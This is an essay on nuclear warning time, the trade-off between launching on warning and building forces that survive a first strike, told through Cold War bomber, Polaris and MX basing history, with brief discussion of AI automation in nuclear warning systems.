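# Nuclear forces built to survive a first strike as an alternative to automated response, and whether AI competition has an equivalent

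## Warning time, and two ways of dealing with too little of it

A ballistic missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. Warning time is the interval between sensors detecting such an attack and the first warhead landing, and since the late 1950s officials in nuclear-armed states have worried that it is too short for a sensible decision. One broad remedy is to respond faster, with better sensors, rehearsed procedures, missiles that fire within minutes of an order and, in the most extreme case, machines that make some of the decisions. The other is to build weapons and communications that will still work after an attack, so that leaders can wait, find out what has happened and then choose a reply. A state can do both, and the United States has. Artificial intelligence has reopened the question because it gives armed forces new ways to respond faster, and because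 rivals racing to build more capable AI may feel a similar pressure not to wait.

Most of the vocabulary comes from Cold War planning. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. Counterforce is the wider practice of aiming at weapons and their command system rather than at cities. Decapitation means killing or cutting off the leaders who could order retaliation. A second-strike force can retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Its survivability is the share of the force and its command system that planners expect to remain usable after an attack. Command and control covers the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders give nuclear orders and crews carry them out.

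A state that rides out an attack absorbs it before deciding whether and how to retaliate. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack and before the warheads land. "Launch under attack" is the official American name for much the same option. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War. The Archive also reports that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, used "launch under attack" for a launch that waited for further confirmation.

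### From launch to impact

Outsiders know the American procedure best. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs it from official documents and interviews with former officials. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost as soon as they light. Ground stations pass the data to NORAD (the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack), Strategic Command (which now runs the nuclear forces) and the Pentagon's command centre. Duty teams work out where the missiles seem to be heading and tell their commanders how confident they are. If the warning is ambiguous, the call goes up through officers and officials before it reaches the White House. In a massive surprise attack, the president would probably hear within minutes of the launch.

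An emergency conference follows over secure lines, while aides hurry the president to a bunker, an aircraft or a motorcade. The head of Strategic Command explains the options, and other advisers join if they can be reached. About ten minutes after launch, ground radars in places such as Greenland, Alaska and Britain can detect the missiles in mid-flight. Radar confirmation matters because radar and infrared sensors rely on different physics, so a natural effect that causes a false reading in one should not cause it in the other. A president under pressure might order a launch before receiving that confirmation.

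To reply, the president picks from a book of prepared strikes, or asks for a new one if there is time, and proves his or her identity with a code on a card. The Pentagon centre turns the order into a coded message of roughly 150 characters and can send it in about a minute. Crews can launch land-based missiles two minutes after receiving the message, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch. A missile is still vulnerable just after it leaves its silo. A 1975 study by the research organisation RAND, in the National Security Archive's collection, allowed about seven minutes between the president's decision and the missiles reaching high altitude.

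Of the thirty minutes, ten go to radar confirmation and seven to getting the missiles clear, which leaves thirteen. Notification, conference and briefing must all fit into that time. This is consistent with the usual estimate, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives, that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis argues that two or three minutes remain at best after officials have established that the attack is real and set aside enough time to launch.

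All of this assumes missiles launched from Russian territory. A submarine closer to the American coast could cut the flight to about fifteen minutes, by the Congressional Research Service's figures. Coastal radars would detect such a missile sooner than one from Siberia, but there would still be almost no time to respond, and the first target might be the command system itself. A 1981 Pentagon study in the National Security Archive's collection put the time between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and attacks on command and communications sites at 3.5 minutes, too short for any combination of equipment and procedure to allow assessment, decision and order. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false alarm in the Carter years, when the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a White House military aide, to report a submarine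 missile off Oregon. The call left him wondering how to use the four or five minutes remaining.

In 1968 American planners worried that submarines could also threaten land-based missiles with a "pindown" attack, in which warheads burst above the silo fields to keep the missiles below from launching. They judged that firing on warning was the best military response but was politically unacceptable.

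### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens falsely showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to another National Security Archive collection. The warning system contained a test scenario simulating a Soviet attack. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress and produced by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, attributes this to human error. In 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. Weeks before the 1979 alarm, Odom had written a memo urging the White House to drop launch under attack from the war plan, arguing that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack.

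The Soviet case came in 1983, when the early-warning system Oko reported an incoming American strike. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, regards it as the most prominent public example of a machine error nearly setting off a nuclear war. How close it came is debatable, since other people would still have had to decide on a launch. But if Petrov had reported the attack as real, they would have had less time than he did and would not have heard his doubts.

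Chambers and colleagues are reassured that staff correctly identified every false American warning before the president had to make a decision, and that the Pentagon has since added safeguards. They think a massive American launch against no threat at all is extremely unlikely, and worry more about a hurried misjudgement in the middle of a real war. That seems fair but incomplete. Staff take the international situation into account when they assess a warning, so the scepticism they showed in 1979 would be harder to sustain if both sides had their forces on alert.

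### When is it better to launch at once?

A simple rule brings out what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the warning is real. Let G be the cost of waiting, meaning what the decision-maker loses, if the threat is real, by delaying the response until it is confirmed. Let C be the cost of launching on a false alarm. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × G, and launching at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Launching is better only if the first exceeds the second, which rearranges to:

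p > C / (C + G)

G measures only the difference that waiting makes, so it leaves out the damage from the incoming warheads, most of which happens either way.

If G equals C, losing the chance to reply would be as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. The threshold is then 0.5, so a leader who thinks the warning is slightly more likely to be true than false should fire. If most of the force will survive and G is a hundredth of C, the threshold rises to 100/101, or about 0.99, and a leader who is 95 per cent sure should still wait. With C set at 100 units, that leader's expected loss is 5 from launching and 0.95 from waiting. If G equalled C, the expected loss from waiting would be 95.

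For strategic missiles, C is enormous. Henry Kissinger, arguing in 1975 that a Soviet first strike would be very hard to carry out, estimated that launching the land-based Minuteman missiles alone on warning would cause 80 million Soviet casualties. A mistaken launch would also bring Soviet retaliation. Speed makes sense where C is small, and the American warning system treats the two situations differently. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes a 2011 Strategic Command document under which warning of short-range missiles, for forces in the field, puts speed first and tolerates more false reports. Much of that warning serves passive defence, such as taking cover, and taking cover needlessly does little harm. If C is a hundredth of G, the threshold drops to about 0.01.

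It is easy to understate G by counting only the obvious part, the missiles lost in their silos. G also includes the ability to command the remaining weapons, since a submarine safe in mid-ocean is little use for retaliation if nobody with authority is alive to give the order or no transmitter is left to send it. Chambers and colleagues point out that a president who thought the communications were fragile, or did not expect to survive, might feel pressed to order a strike even with plenty of weapons out of danger. G also includes any chance to destroy enemy weapons before they are launched.

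### Better sensors or tougher forces

In the rule, faster and more accurate sensors let a leader know sooner and more reliably whether p is near one or near zero, while survivability changes G.

How far sensors can raise p depends on how rare real attacks are. In 1969 a White House analyst expected the new warning satellite to give perhaps one false alarm a year, whereas half of all initial reports from an over-the-horizon radar of the time were false. If, for illustration, a real attack comes once in a hundred years and the satellite never misses one, then over a century it reports one real attack and a hundred false ones, so p after a single report is about 0.01. Confirmation from a radar that would wrongly confirm only one false report in 10,000 raises p to about 0.99, which only just reaches the threshold for a state whose G is a hundredth of C.

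It also depends on the two sensors failing independently. The 1979 scenario was inside the computer system that handled the warnings, and the difference in physics between satellites and radars offers less protection against errors there. The satellites and other sensors did still help staff disprove the attack. The 2011 instruction says that operators can adjust the rate of false reports but "never" eliminate them.

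Machine learning could make missile warning more reliable. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software under development for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. It also describes proposals to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles or to detect a malfunctioning sensor. Recognizing an attack sooner could also give the president more minutes to decide. But developers have no set of past nuclear attacks to train on, so they would have to use simulated ones. People may also rely on the software too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which volunteers did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse,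 missing events it failed to flag and following its wrong advice even when other, fully valid indicators contradicted it. A better machine could therefore leave an officer in Petrov's position with a worse estimate of p.

Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, was an early champion of the other approach, paying for a lower G. General Bernard Schriever wanted money for an early-warning satellite called MIDAS, which would improve p, and told him it would allow launch on warning. By one witness's account, McNamara was furious and replied that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it took 10,000 Minuteman missiles to ensure that enough survived. In August 1962 he ruled against deploying MIDAS because it was too expensive, it duplicated other systems, and hardened silos had made early warning less important.

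A low G helps with every alarm, including kinds that no engineer foresaw. It creates slack, meaning extra time for people to decide, by making it less harmful to wait. It can also calm the other side. If A's missiles are vulnerable, A has reason to fire on weak evidence. B knows this, so it has more reason to believe its own alarms and to consider striking first. K. Wayne Smith, a Nixon White House official, had a similar objection to launch on warning. He feared that it might push one side or the other to act rashly in a crisis.

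But the forces must actually be able to survive a first strike, and ensuring that can be expensive. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran official, feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos, and he set out the options. The United States could acquire a first-strike capability of its own, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and move entirely to sea. He thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but admitted that the United States might be forced into it.

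### The case for prompt launch

Defenders of prompt launch can accept the rule but object that it applies only after a warning has appeared, when their main concern is whether an attack ever comes. Chambers and colleagues argue that an attacker confident of destroying the missiles in their silos may hope to leave the victim with a small force and no choice but to give in. That hope is much harder to hold if the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive, and if a president with minutes to think might send hundreds of weapons in reply. Harold Brown, later Carter's defense secretary, thought along these lines in 1970. G does not include this kind of benefit, which comes from making an attack less likely in the first place.

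Waiting can also be a mistake. If a president who is short of time distrusts the assessment and waits while the enemy prepares further strikes, cities may be destroyed that a counterforce strike would have saved. Having the option to launch on warning does not oblige anyone to use it. Under Reagan's 1981 directive on nuclear planning, the United States would not rely on launch on warning irrevocably, but would leave Soviet planners uncertain about what it would do.

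These are serious arguments, and the deterrent one is strongest for a state whose ability to retaliate really is in doubt. Where retaliation is close to certain anyway, the threat to fire early adds less, and some risk of firing at nothing remains. A Pentagon study of 1978 granted that a credible launch-under-attack option might strengthen deterrence, yet rejected it as a substitute for modernising the missile force. A president could decide in a few minutes, its authors wrote, but should not have to as a matter of policy. Odom's objection was more practical: the option in the war plan aimed largely at Soviet silos that would already be empty, so it would save little. Chambers and colleagues want to keep prompt launch, and also put more survivable forces and communications among their most important recommendations, so that a president is less likely to face pressure to use it. (A later proposal,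 decide under attack, would delay the retaliation order for hours and let the president recall it.)

### Confidence in retaliation and the appeal of automation

If survivable forces make waiting less dangerous, they should also make automation that saves time but is less reliable less appealing. Horowitz hypothesizes that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to adopt risky uses of AI that could speed up escalation beyond human control. He suggests that this confidence may be one reason why senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions. North Korea or even Pakistan, which may see their arsenals as highly vulnerable, might find automation more tempting.

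Armed forces have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems, and he acknowledges that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about the effect on stability. The hypothesis rests on reasoning about incentives, and other incentives could outweigh the ones it describes. For example, an autocrat who distrusts his own officers may want machines in the chain of command even if his submarines could survive a first strike.

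Russia doesn't fit neatly with the idea that survivable forces make automation less appealing. Chambers and colleagues describe its nuclear forces as quite survivable, yet Russian leaders and commentators have shown interest in nuclear-armed drones, including a long-range torpedo called Poseidon. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's perceived weakness in conventional arms, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means that interest in automation depends on more than confidence in a second strike. Automation can also help secure a second strike, as well as reflect doubts about it. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system, to pass on the order to retaliate if the leadership had fallen silent. Confidence in a second strike could also fade if AI makes submarines and mobile missiles easier to find.

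## American bombers and the Polaris submarine, 1951 to 1967

In the early 1950s the American nuclear force consisted almost entirely of bombers. Strategic Air Command planned to move most of them overseas when a war began and attack from there. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND for advice on bases. A team led by the analyst Albert Wohlstetter studied how many bombers would still be able to fly after a Soviet attack, a question the war plans had largely neglected.

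### Bombers on the ground

In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) studied the bomber force planned for 1956 to 1961, mainly about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers. A B-47 could hit a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Soviet industrial targets were at least 3,300 miles from bases in the United States, so the bombers needed overseas bases or refuelling on the way. The team estimated the cost of destroying the same set of Soviet industrial targets under each of four basing and refuelling arrangements, while Soviet bombers were attacking the American bases.

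| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Bombers operate from overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Moderate cost if the Soviet Union uses 30 bombs against the force; as expensive as air refuelling if it uses 120 |
| Bombers operate from overseas bases farther back | Worst of the four: long flights, and bases that are still easy to destroy |
| Bombers fly from the United States and refuel in the air | Safer bases, but tankers take up most of the budget |
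| Bombers fly from the United States and refuel briefly on the ground overseas | Cheapest, and little affected by the size of the Soviet attack |

Before counting losses on the ground, a campaign with air refuelling cost 3.2 times as much as one with ground refuelling.

Bombers at home were in danger too. If the Soviet Union used 120 bombs against American bases that had too little warning, it could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers. If there was enough warning to fly the bombers away, losses fell below 20 per cent. Overseas bases would rarely get enough warning, since five-sixths of those planned were within 100 miles of the sea and radar coverage there was poor. Building more bases helped only until the Soviet Union built more bombs, but a bomber that had already left was safe however many bombs fell. Ground refuelling was therefore attractive, because a bomber would spend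 only two or three hours on a base near Soviet territory.

The team also wanted to automate part of the response. Radar operators were constantly tracking aircraft they couldn't identify, and if a running statistical count of these "unknowns" passed a threshold, the bombers would evacuate without waiting for a commander. The Air Force could set the threshold low enough for false alarms to send the bombers up two or three times a year, which would serve as practice. This makes sense by the rule in the previous section, because an unnecessary evacuation does little harm (C is small). The team insisted on separating the plan for evacuating bombers from the plan for attacking with them.

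RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) tested the American plans for 1961 against an attack by 500 Soviet heavy bombers. In this scenario, radar detected the attack an average of more than four hours before the bombers reached their targets. Even so, only 12 per cent of the American aircraft got away ready for combat, because most needed many hours to assemble a crew and get the bombing system working. The scenario overstated the size of the attack, since the Soviet Union never built that many heavy bombers. But the delay was on the American side, and RAND thought its estimate of that delay was optimistic.

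### Why having weapons was not enough

The bases study was secret. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, made the general argument in public, a year after Sputnik. Most commentators believed that once both sides had hydrogen bombs, neither would dare to attack. Wohlstetter replied that they were counting weapons before the attack, when what deters an enemy is the weapons that can still reach their targets after it. A force able to "strike second" must clear six hurdles:

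1. operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost, without serious accidents or false alarms;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. receive a decision to retaliate, which someone must make and communicate;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission;
5. get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
6. destroy the target despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

Modest losses at each hurdle compound because a weapon has to clear all of them. If four-fifths of the remaining weapons cleared each of the last five hurdles, only about a third of the force would destroy its targets (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The enemy can also attack wherever the force is weakest.

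The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten obsolete American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the ten were at separate bases in very strong shelters, the chance of any one surviving was about one in a million. This answers Rovere's example well, but it doesn't settle how much retaliation is enough. George Kennan, the former diplomat, thought the American concern about surprise attack was obsessive. Wohlstetter replied that Soviet leaders would compare risks, and might accept terrible losses if they expected to lose a smaller war or to be attacked themselves. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War.

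His case for protecting the force depends less on how one reads Soviet intentions. If each side could disarm the other by shooting first, he wrote, they would be like gunfighters in a Western, and delay would be extraordinarily risky for both. Both could safely take precautions against starting a war by accident if each knew it could retaliate whatever happened.

### Dispersal and ground alert

The Air Force planned to spread its bombers from 29 home bases in 1956 to 55 by 1962. RAND wanted it to disperse them faster and to move units away from the coasts, at a cost of about $550 million over six years. Together with new radar covering the southern approaches, these changes would raise the average time between the first radar contact and the first bombs from 45 minutes to more than two hours.

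The trouble with dispersal was that a bomber squadron cost far more than the missiles needed to destroy it. A heavy bomber squadron and its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while by Wohlstetter's figures an intercontinental missile that might destroy them cost about $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the cost ratio favoured the attacker by ten to one or more. Missiles would also eliminate the two hours of warning. In 1954, Wohlstetter and Hoffman had already concluded in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned for the 1950s would be useless against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning.

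Ground alert was meant to make use of whatever warning there was. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes how Strategic Air Command put a growing share of its bombers on 15-minute alert in the later 1950s. RAND had estimated that its own measures for a faster response would cost $357 million over six years, but doubted that the command could keep even a third of the force ready, because it was short of crews and mechanics. The new missile-warning radars would give about 15 minutes' notice, so if a bomber needed 15 minutes to get away, no one would have time to think before sending it.

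### Bombers that could turn back

The best solution to this problem was to let the bombers take off before anyone had decided on war. In 1958 Eisenhower approved a procedure called positive control, or "fail-safe". Bombers would take off on warning, fly to points outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received a definite order to attack.

The alternative was to send the bombers to attack unless recalled, and Wohlstetter explained why this would be so dangerous. If 500 bombers took off on a false alarm and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the recall message, the chance that at least one would fly on and start a war would be about 39 per cent. Under positive control, the same rate of radio failure would keep an average of half a bomber out of a real attack.

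Positive control gave leaders hours to decide and cost little more than keeping bombers on alert. It still depended on working radio links and enough warning to get the bombers off the ground. It could also alarm the other side. In 1958 Soviet diplomats complained at the United Nations about American bombers flying towards their country. They relied on a press report that wrongly described mass take-offs whenever radar showed a false target. Wohlstetter thought it a mistake to dismiss such complaints as propaganda, and observed that aerial reconnaissance could not show where a fail-safe flight would end. A mass take-off might therefore have made Soviet leaders feel they had no time to think, even though its purpose was to give an American president longer to decide.

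An airborne alert kept some armed bombers in the air all the time, so they didn't need warning of an attack. Wohlstetter worked out from congressional testimony that the average bomber flew only 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, and often without bombs or a full load of fuel, though many people believed that a third of the force was already on airborne alert. Keeping a third of the force up would have been extremely expensive because the aircraft were designed for speed and range rather than endurance. In the 1960s the Air Force settled for about a dozen B-52s at a time, flying missions of roughly 24 hours, which meant a president could wait most of a day before deciding whether to use that small part of the force.

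Accidents ended the airborne alert flights with nuclear weapons. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, on the Spanish coast, killing seven airmen. The bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell, and the conventional explosives in two of them went off, scattering plutonium over farmland. The Navy took about eighty days to recover a third from the sea. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, in Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated, again spreading plutonium, and the United States stopped the flights soon afterwards.

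Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but Thule came close to a dangerous false alarm. The base had one of the main missile-warning radars, and the bomber was there to watch it and report if it was destroyed. A nuclear explosion at the base could have cut off contact with both the radar and the aircraft, as the start of a Soviet attack would have. The airborne alert was meant to give leaders more time, but it could have given them very strong evidence that they had none. It did well at Wohlstetter's second hurdle but failed at the first.

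### Concrete and the sea

RAND's most striking numbers were for shelters. A missile of the kind expected in 1960 would carry a one-megaton warhead, and half of all shots would land within five nautical miles of the target. (This distance is the circular error probable, or CEP.) If R is the distance at which the warhead destroys the target, the usual formula for the chance that one missile succeeds is:

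1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

For a bomber in the open, R was about 26,000 feet, or 4.3 nautical miles, which gives a chance of about 0.4. Concrete shelters built to withstand 200 pounds per square inch reduced R so much that the Soviet Union would need 16,800 missiles, instead of 250, to destroy 80 per cent of the force. Each shelter for a B-52 would cost about $1.6 million.

The Air Force did not build hardened shelters for its bombers, but it put the Minuteman missile in hardened silos for the same reason. If a silo survives an attack, its owner can take as long as it wants to decide how to respond. But the number of missiles an attacker needs is proportional to the square of their error, so if they landed within one mile of the target instead of five, the number would fall by a factor of 25, from 16,800 to about 670. Hardening was effective only while missiles were inaccurate, and engineers on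 both sides were working to improve their accuracy.

A submarine at sea could survive a first strike even if the enemy's weapons were accurate. The Navy had first planned to put the Army's Jupiter missile on ships, but Jupiter was large and used liquid oxygen, which was awkward and dangerous to handle at sea. By 1956 solid fuel and the prospect of much lighter warheads made a smaller missile practical, and the Navy began developing Polaris. The submarine *George Washington* left on the first patrol in November 1960, carrying 16 missiles with a range of about 1,200 nautical miles. By 1967 the United States had 41 such submarines. Each cost roughly $100 million, excluding its missiles, and had two full crews, so one could take it to sea while the other rested and trained.

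A president could wait days or weeks before using the submarines as long as nobody could find them, though it is now less certain that they can still hide. Wohlstetter saw this advantage in 1958 but warned against treating Polaris as a complete solution. It had severe problems at the third hurdle, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the transmitters. Its small, inaccurate warheads were also poor at destroying protected targets. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons with an average error of two miles could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. It would take about 60 if the people had strong shelters, and missile silos would be even harder to destroy.

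### The first argument over launch on warning

Before Polaris and Minuteman were ready, some officials thought firing early was the natural way to protect missiles. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a scientist at MIT, told Eisenhower that infrared sensors might detect Soviet missile launches early enough for the United States to fire its own missiles before they were destroyed. This was reasonable at the time because the first American missiles were few and poorly protected, so waiting might well have meant losing them.

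The radars that would supply the warning were under construction at Thule, in Alaska and in northern England. The first station of this Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, or BMEWS, was in service by the end of 1960. In July of that year the planning staff of the National Security Council considered whether 15 minutes' notice from BMEWS should change American policy. The staff doubted that the radars would be reliable enough, and thought it essential not to launch missiles on a false warning because missiles, unlike bombers, could not be recalled. Wohlstetter had reached the same conclusion about missiles, and added that leaders would need clearer evidence before firing them, take longer to decide and be less likely to fire at all.

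The planners preferred a bomb alarm, a set of sensors around likely targets that would report nuclear explosions. RAND had estimated that 336 detectors covering the bomber bases would cost about $3 million, far less than the other remedies. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, interprets the planners as tacitly willing to retaliate once the sensors had confirmed explosions. A bomb alarm gives no warning before the first impact, but it provides much stronger evidence of an attack.

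A similar disagreement arose in NATO. General Lauris Norstad, the alliance's commander in Europe, wanted a missile force that could react within two to five minutes of a warning. He also wanted the force to be able to survive an attack, and Gerard Smith, who directed policy planning at the State Department, asked why it would then need to react instantly.

Robert McNamara's outburst about 10,000 Minuteman missiles suggests he agreed with Smith, but the story comes from one interview that Jack Ruina, who ran the Pentagon's research agency at the time of the outburst, gave long afterwards. McNamara's own letters are less clear. In November 1961 he told Senator John Stennis that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, hold an emergency conference, send the order and launch every alert bomber, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the older Atlas Ds. Burr doubts this would have worked,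 because the Atlas was cumbersome and crews had to fuel it before launch.

The two statements are compatible. Stennis had asked whether a launch was possible, and McNamara could say yes while being determined never to order one. His decisions fit Ruina's account fairly well: he rejected the MIDAS satellite and paid for hardened silos and submarines. But he bought 1,000 Minuteman missiles, not 10,000, and his department benefited from the possibility of launch on warning despite a lack of enthusiasm for it. In 1967 his aide Alain Enthoven listed "launch-on-warning tactics" among the things that gave Soviet planners a great deal to worry about.

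### What Polaris changed

Once Polaris was at sea, the United States no longer had to fire quickly to be able to retaliate. Even if a surprise attack destroyed every bomber and silo, hundreds of warheads would remain. This removes the largest part of G, the loss from waiting, in the previous section's rule.

Other parts of G remained. The Air Force assigned Minuteman to about 600 "time-urgent" targets, mostly Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, which it hoped to destroy before they could be used against the United States or its allies. At 1.67 missiles per target, to allow for failures, this comes to almost exactly the 1,000 missiles that McNamara approved. Polaris was too inaccurate for much of this work. Speed was therefore still valuable for limiting damage, though no longer necessary for retaliation. When the first 20 Minuteman missiles went into their silos during the Cuban missile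 crisis, the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that all of them would eventually be able to launch within thirty seconds.

Fragile communications were another reason to act quickly, no matter how safe the submarines were. According to Wainstein and colleagues, Strategic Air Command still considered its command and control highly vulnerable in 1960 and had only begun to plan an airborne command post that could work after an attack.

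In 1968, when all 41 submarines were in service, planners at Strategic Air Command still favoured firing missiles on warning as the answer to a pindown attack. The National Security Archive reports that they expected the political objections to weaken as warning systems improved.

Polaris probably made it easier for civilian leaders to refuse launch on warning, because refusing no longer put retaliation at risk. It is hard to be sure, because they might have refused anyway for lack of good information. The satellites that would make launch on warning more practical were not in service until the early 1970s. Once the satellites were working, the policy changed despite the submarines. An option to launch under attack entered the war plan in 1979, twelve years after the last of the 41 submarines joined the fleet.

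## The MX missile: hide it or launch it on warning, 1974 to 1983

By the time an option to launch under attack entered the war plan, submarines had made American retaliation secure, but the missiles on land were getting easier to destroy. About 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 50 older Titans stood in fixed silos, and the Soviet Union knew where they were. In 1974 the Air Force began work on a larger missile called MX, for "missile, experimental", which would carry ten accurate warheads. Officials spent nine years arguing about where to put it. Most proposals were to hide the missile or move it around so that it could survive an attack. The main alternative was to leave it in a silo and fire it before Soviet warheads arrived.

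### Why silos were no longer safe

By the formula used earlier for bomber shelters, a warhead has a 16 per cent chance of destroying a silo if its usual miss distance (CEP) is twice the radius within which it can destroy the silo. The chance rises to 94 per cent if the CEP is half that radius. Soviet engineers made accuracy improvements of this kind during the 1970s.

They also put several warheads on each missile. With one warhead per missile, an attacker had to use at least one missile for every silo it destroyed. A Soviet SS-18 with ten warheads could threaten ten silos, or five if planners assigned two warheads to each. In *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, Medalia (1981) calculated for Congress that the Soviets could destroy most of the 2,152 American warheads on land with 1,052 of their own, one for each American silo. That was only a quarter of the Soviet warheads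 suited to the job. Harold Brown, by then defense secretary, warned that planners had to assume a surprise attack could destroy the land-based missiles "within a very short time" (*Insuring Survivability*, Heritage Foundation, 1980).

Some engineers thought the danger was only theoretical. Neither side had ever flown missiles over the North Pole, so unknown variations in gravity might send them off course. The first explosions could destroy or deflect warheads arriving just behind them, an effect called fratricide. Thousands of warheads would have to arrive on a precise schedule in an attack that nobody could rehearse. The Air Force replied that satellites had measured the gravity variations well, and that the United States should not rely on Soviet timing errors to protect its missiles. The sceptics were probably right that a cautious Soviet leader would have had little confidence in such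 an attack, but American officials also worried about a leader who believed it would work.

If the United States had lost every silo, it would still have had its submarines and many of its bombers. But, according to Medalia, land-based missiles provided almost all of its ability to destroy hardened targets quickly. Waiting was therefore a modest risk if a president wanted only to be able to retaliate, and a much larger one if he wanted to destroy Soviet missiles before they were launched.

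### Hiding 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

In 1976 Congress insisted that MX have a land-based basing system that could survive an attack. The Pentagon also considered many other basing systems. DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a technical history from a defence information centre, mentions a 1980 summary of 30 concepts, some of which put the missiles in orbit or under water.

In September 1979, Carter chose to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, and crews would occasionally move it from one to another. Soviet planners would not know which shelter in each cluster held the missile, so they would have to attack all of them.

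The 200 missiles would carry 2,000 warheads, or 0.43 for each shelter (2,000 ÷ 4,600). Each shelter that the Soviet Union destroyed would therefore cost the United States an average of 0.43 warheads, whereas a hit on a silo containing an MX would cost ten. To see what a whole attack would do, suppose that 85 per cent of Soviet warheads work, as Medalia does, and that each working warhead destroys its shelter. If W is the number of attacking warheads, and there are no more of them than shelters, the number of missiles that survive is:

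200 × (1 − 0.85 × W / 4,600)

With more than 4,600 warheads, the attacker can aim a second one at some of the shelters.

| Soviet warheads used | MX missiles surviving, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 2,700 | 100 |
| 4,600 | 30 |
| 7,000 | 17 |
| 9,200 | 4 or 5 |

If the 200 missiles were in ordinary silos, 400 warheads would be enough to leave only four or five.

Supporters of the shelters thought these numbers would discourage an attack. Medalia cites an estimate by John Collins, a colleague at the Congressional Research Service, that the Soviet Union had 4,216 of the warheads best suited to such an attack at the start of 1981. With the shelters in place, hitting every American shelter and silo once would take 5,452, so the Soviet Union would use up its best weapons and still face American submarines and bombers. Supporters also expected the Soviet Union to see that adding warheads was futile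 and to negotiate limits.

Critics expected the Soviet Union to add warheads anyway. The United States would need 1.7 more shelters for every extra Soviet warhead to keep 100 of the 200 missiles safe. The SS-18 had flown with at most ten warheads, but critics thought it could carry twenty smaller ones. Putting twenty on each of the 308 Soviet SS-18s would alone add 3,080 warheads and require more than 5,200 new shelters.

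The most thorough comparison of the options was *MX Missile Basing* (1981), by Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment. The office estimated, in figures Medalia quotes, that without treaty limits the Soviet Union could aim 7,000 warheads at the shelters in 1990 and 12,000 in 1995. For 100 missiles to survive, the United States would need 360 missiles and 8,250 shelters by 1990, and 550 missiles and 12,500 shelters by 1995. (With these numbers, the formula above gives 100 and 101 survivors.) Construction would take so long that the government would have to guess the size of the Soviet force years ahead.

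A smaller system would have protected very few missiles. In 1981 the Reagan administration considered putting 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters, but 2,000 Soviet warheads could have destroyed all but about two of the missiles.

### Keeping the secret

This arithmetic depended on the Soviet Union not knowing which shelters held missiles. If it found out, it could attack 200 shelters instead of 4,600. Heat, weight, magnetism, radiation or other signs could reveal a missile, and one reliable sign would be enough. The Air Force planned to put a 500,000-pound steel and concrete dummy in each empty shelter. Whenever the transporter visited one shelter in a cluster, it would stop at all 23, and at each it would swap a dummy for a missile, a missile for a dummy, or one dummy for another.

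Nobody could be sure that the concealment was working. A Soviet intelligence success would leave no trace, and the missiles would have to stay hidden even from sensors not yet invented. Supporters answered that Soviet leaders could not be sure either, and would hardly risk their country on the belief that they had found every missile. That is a fair point about a surprise attack, but an American president who suspected that the Soviets had located the missiles would feel the same pressure to fire early that the shelters were meant to remove.

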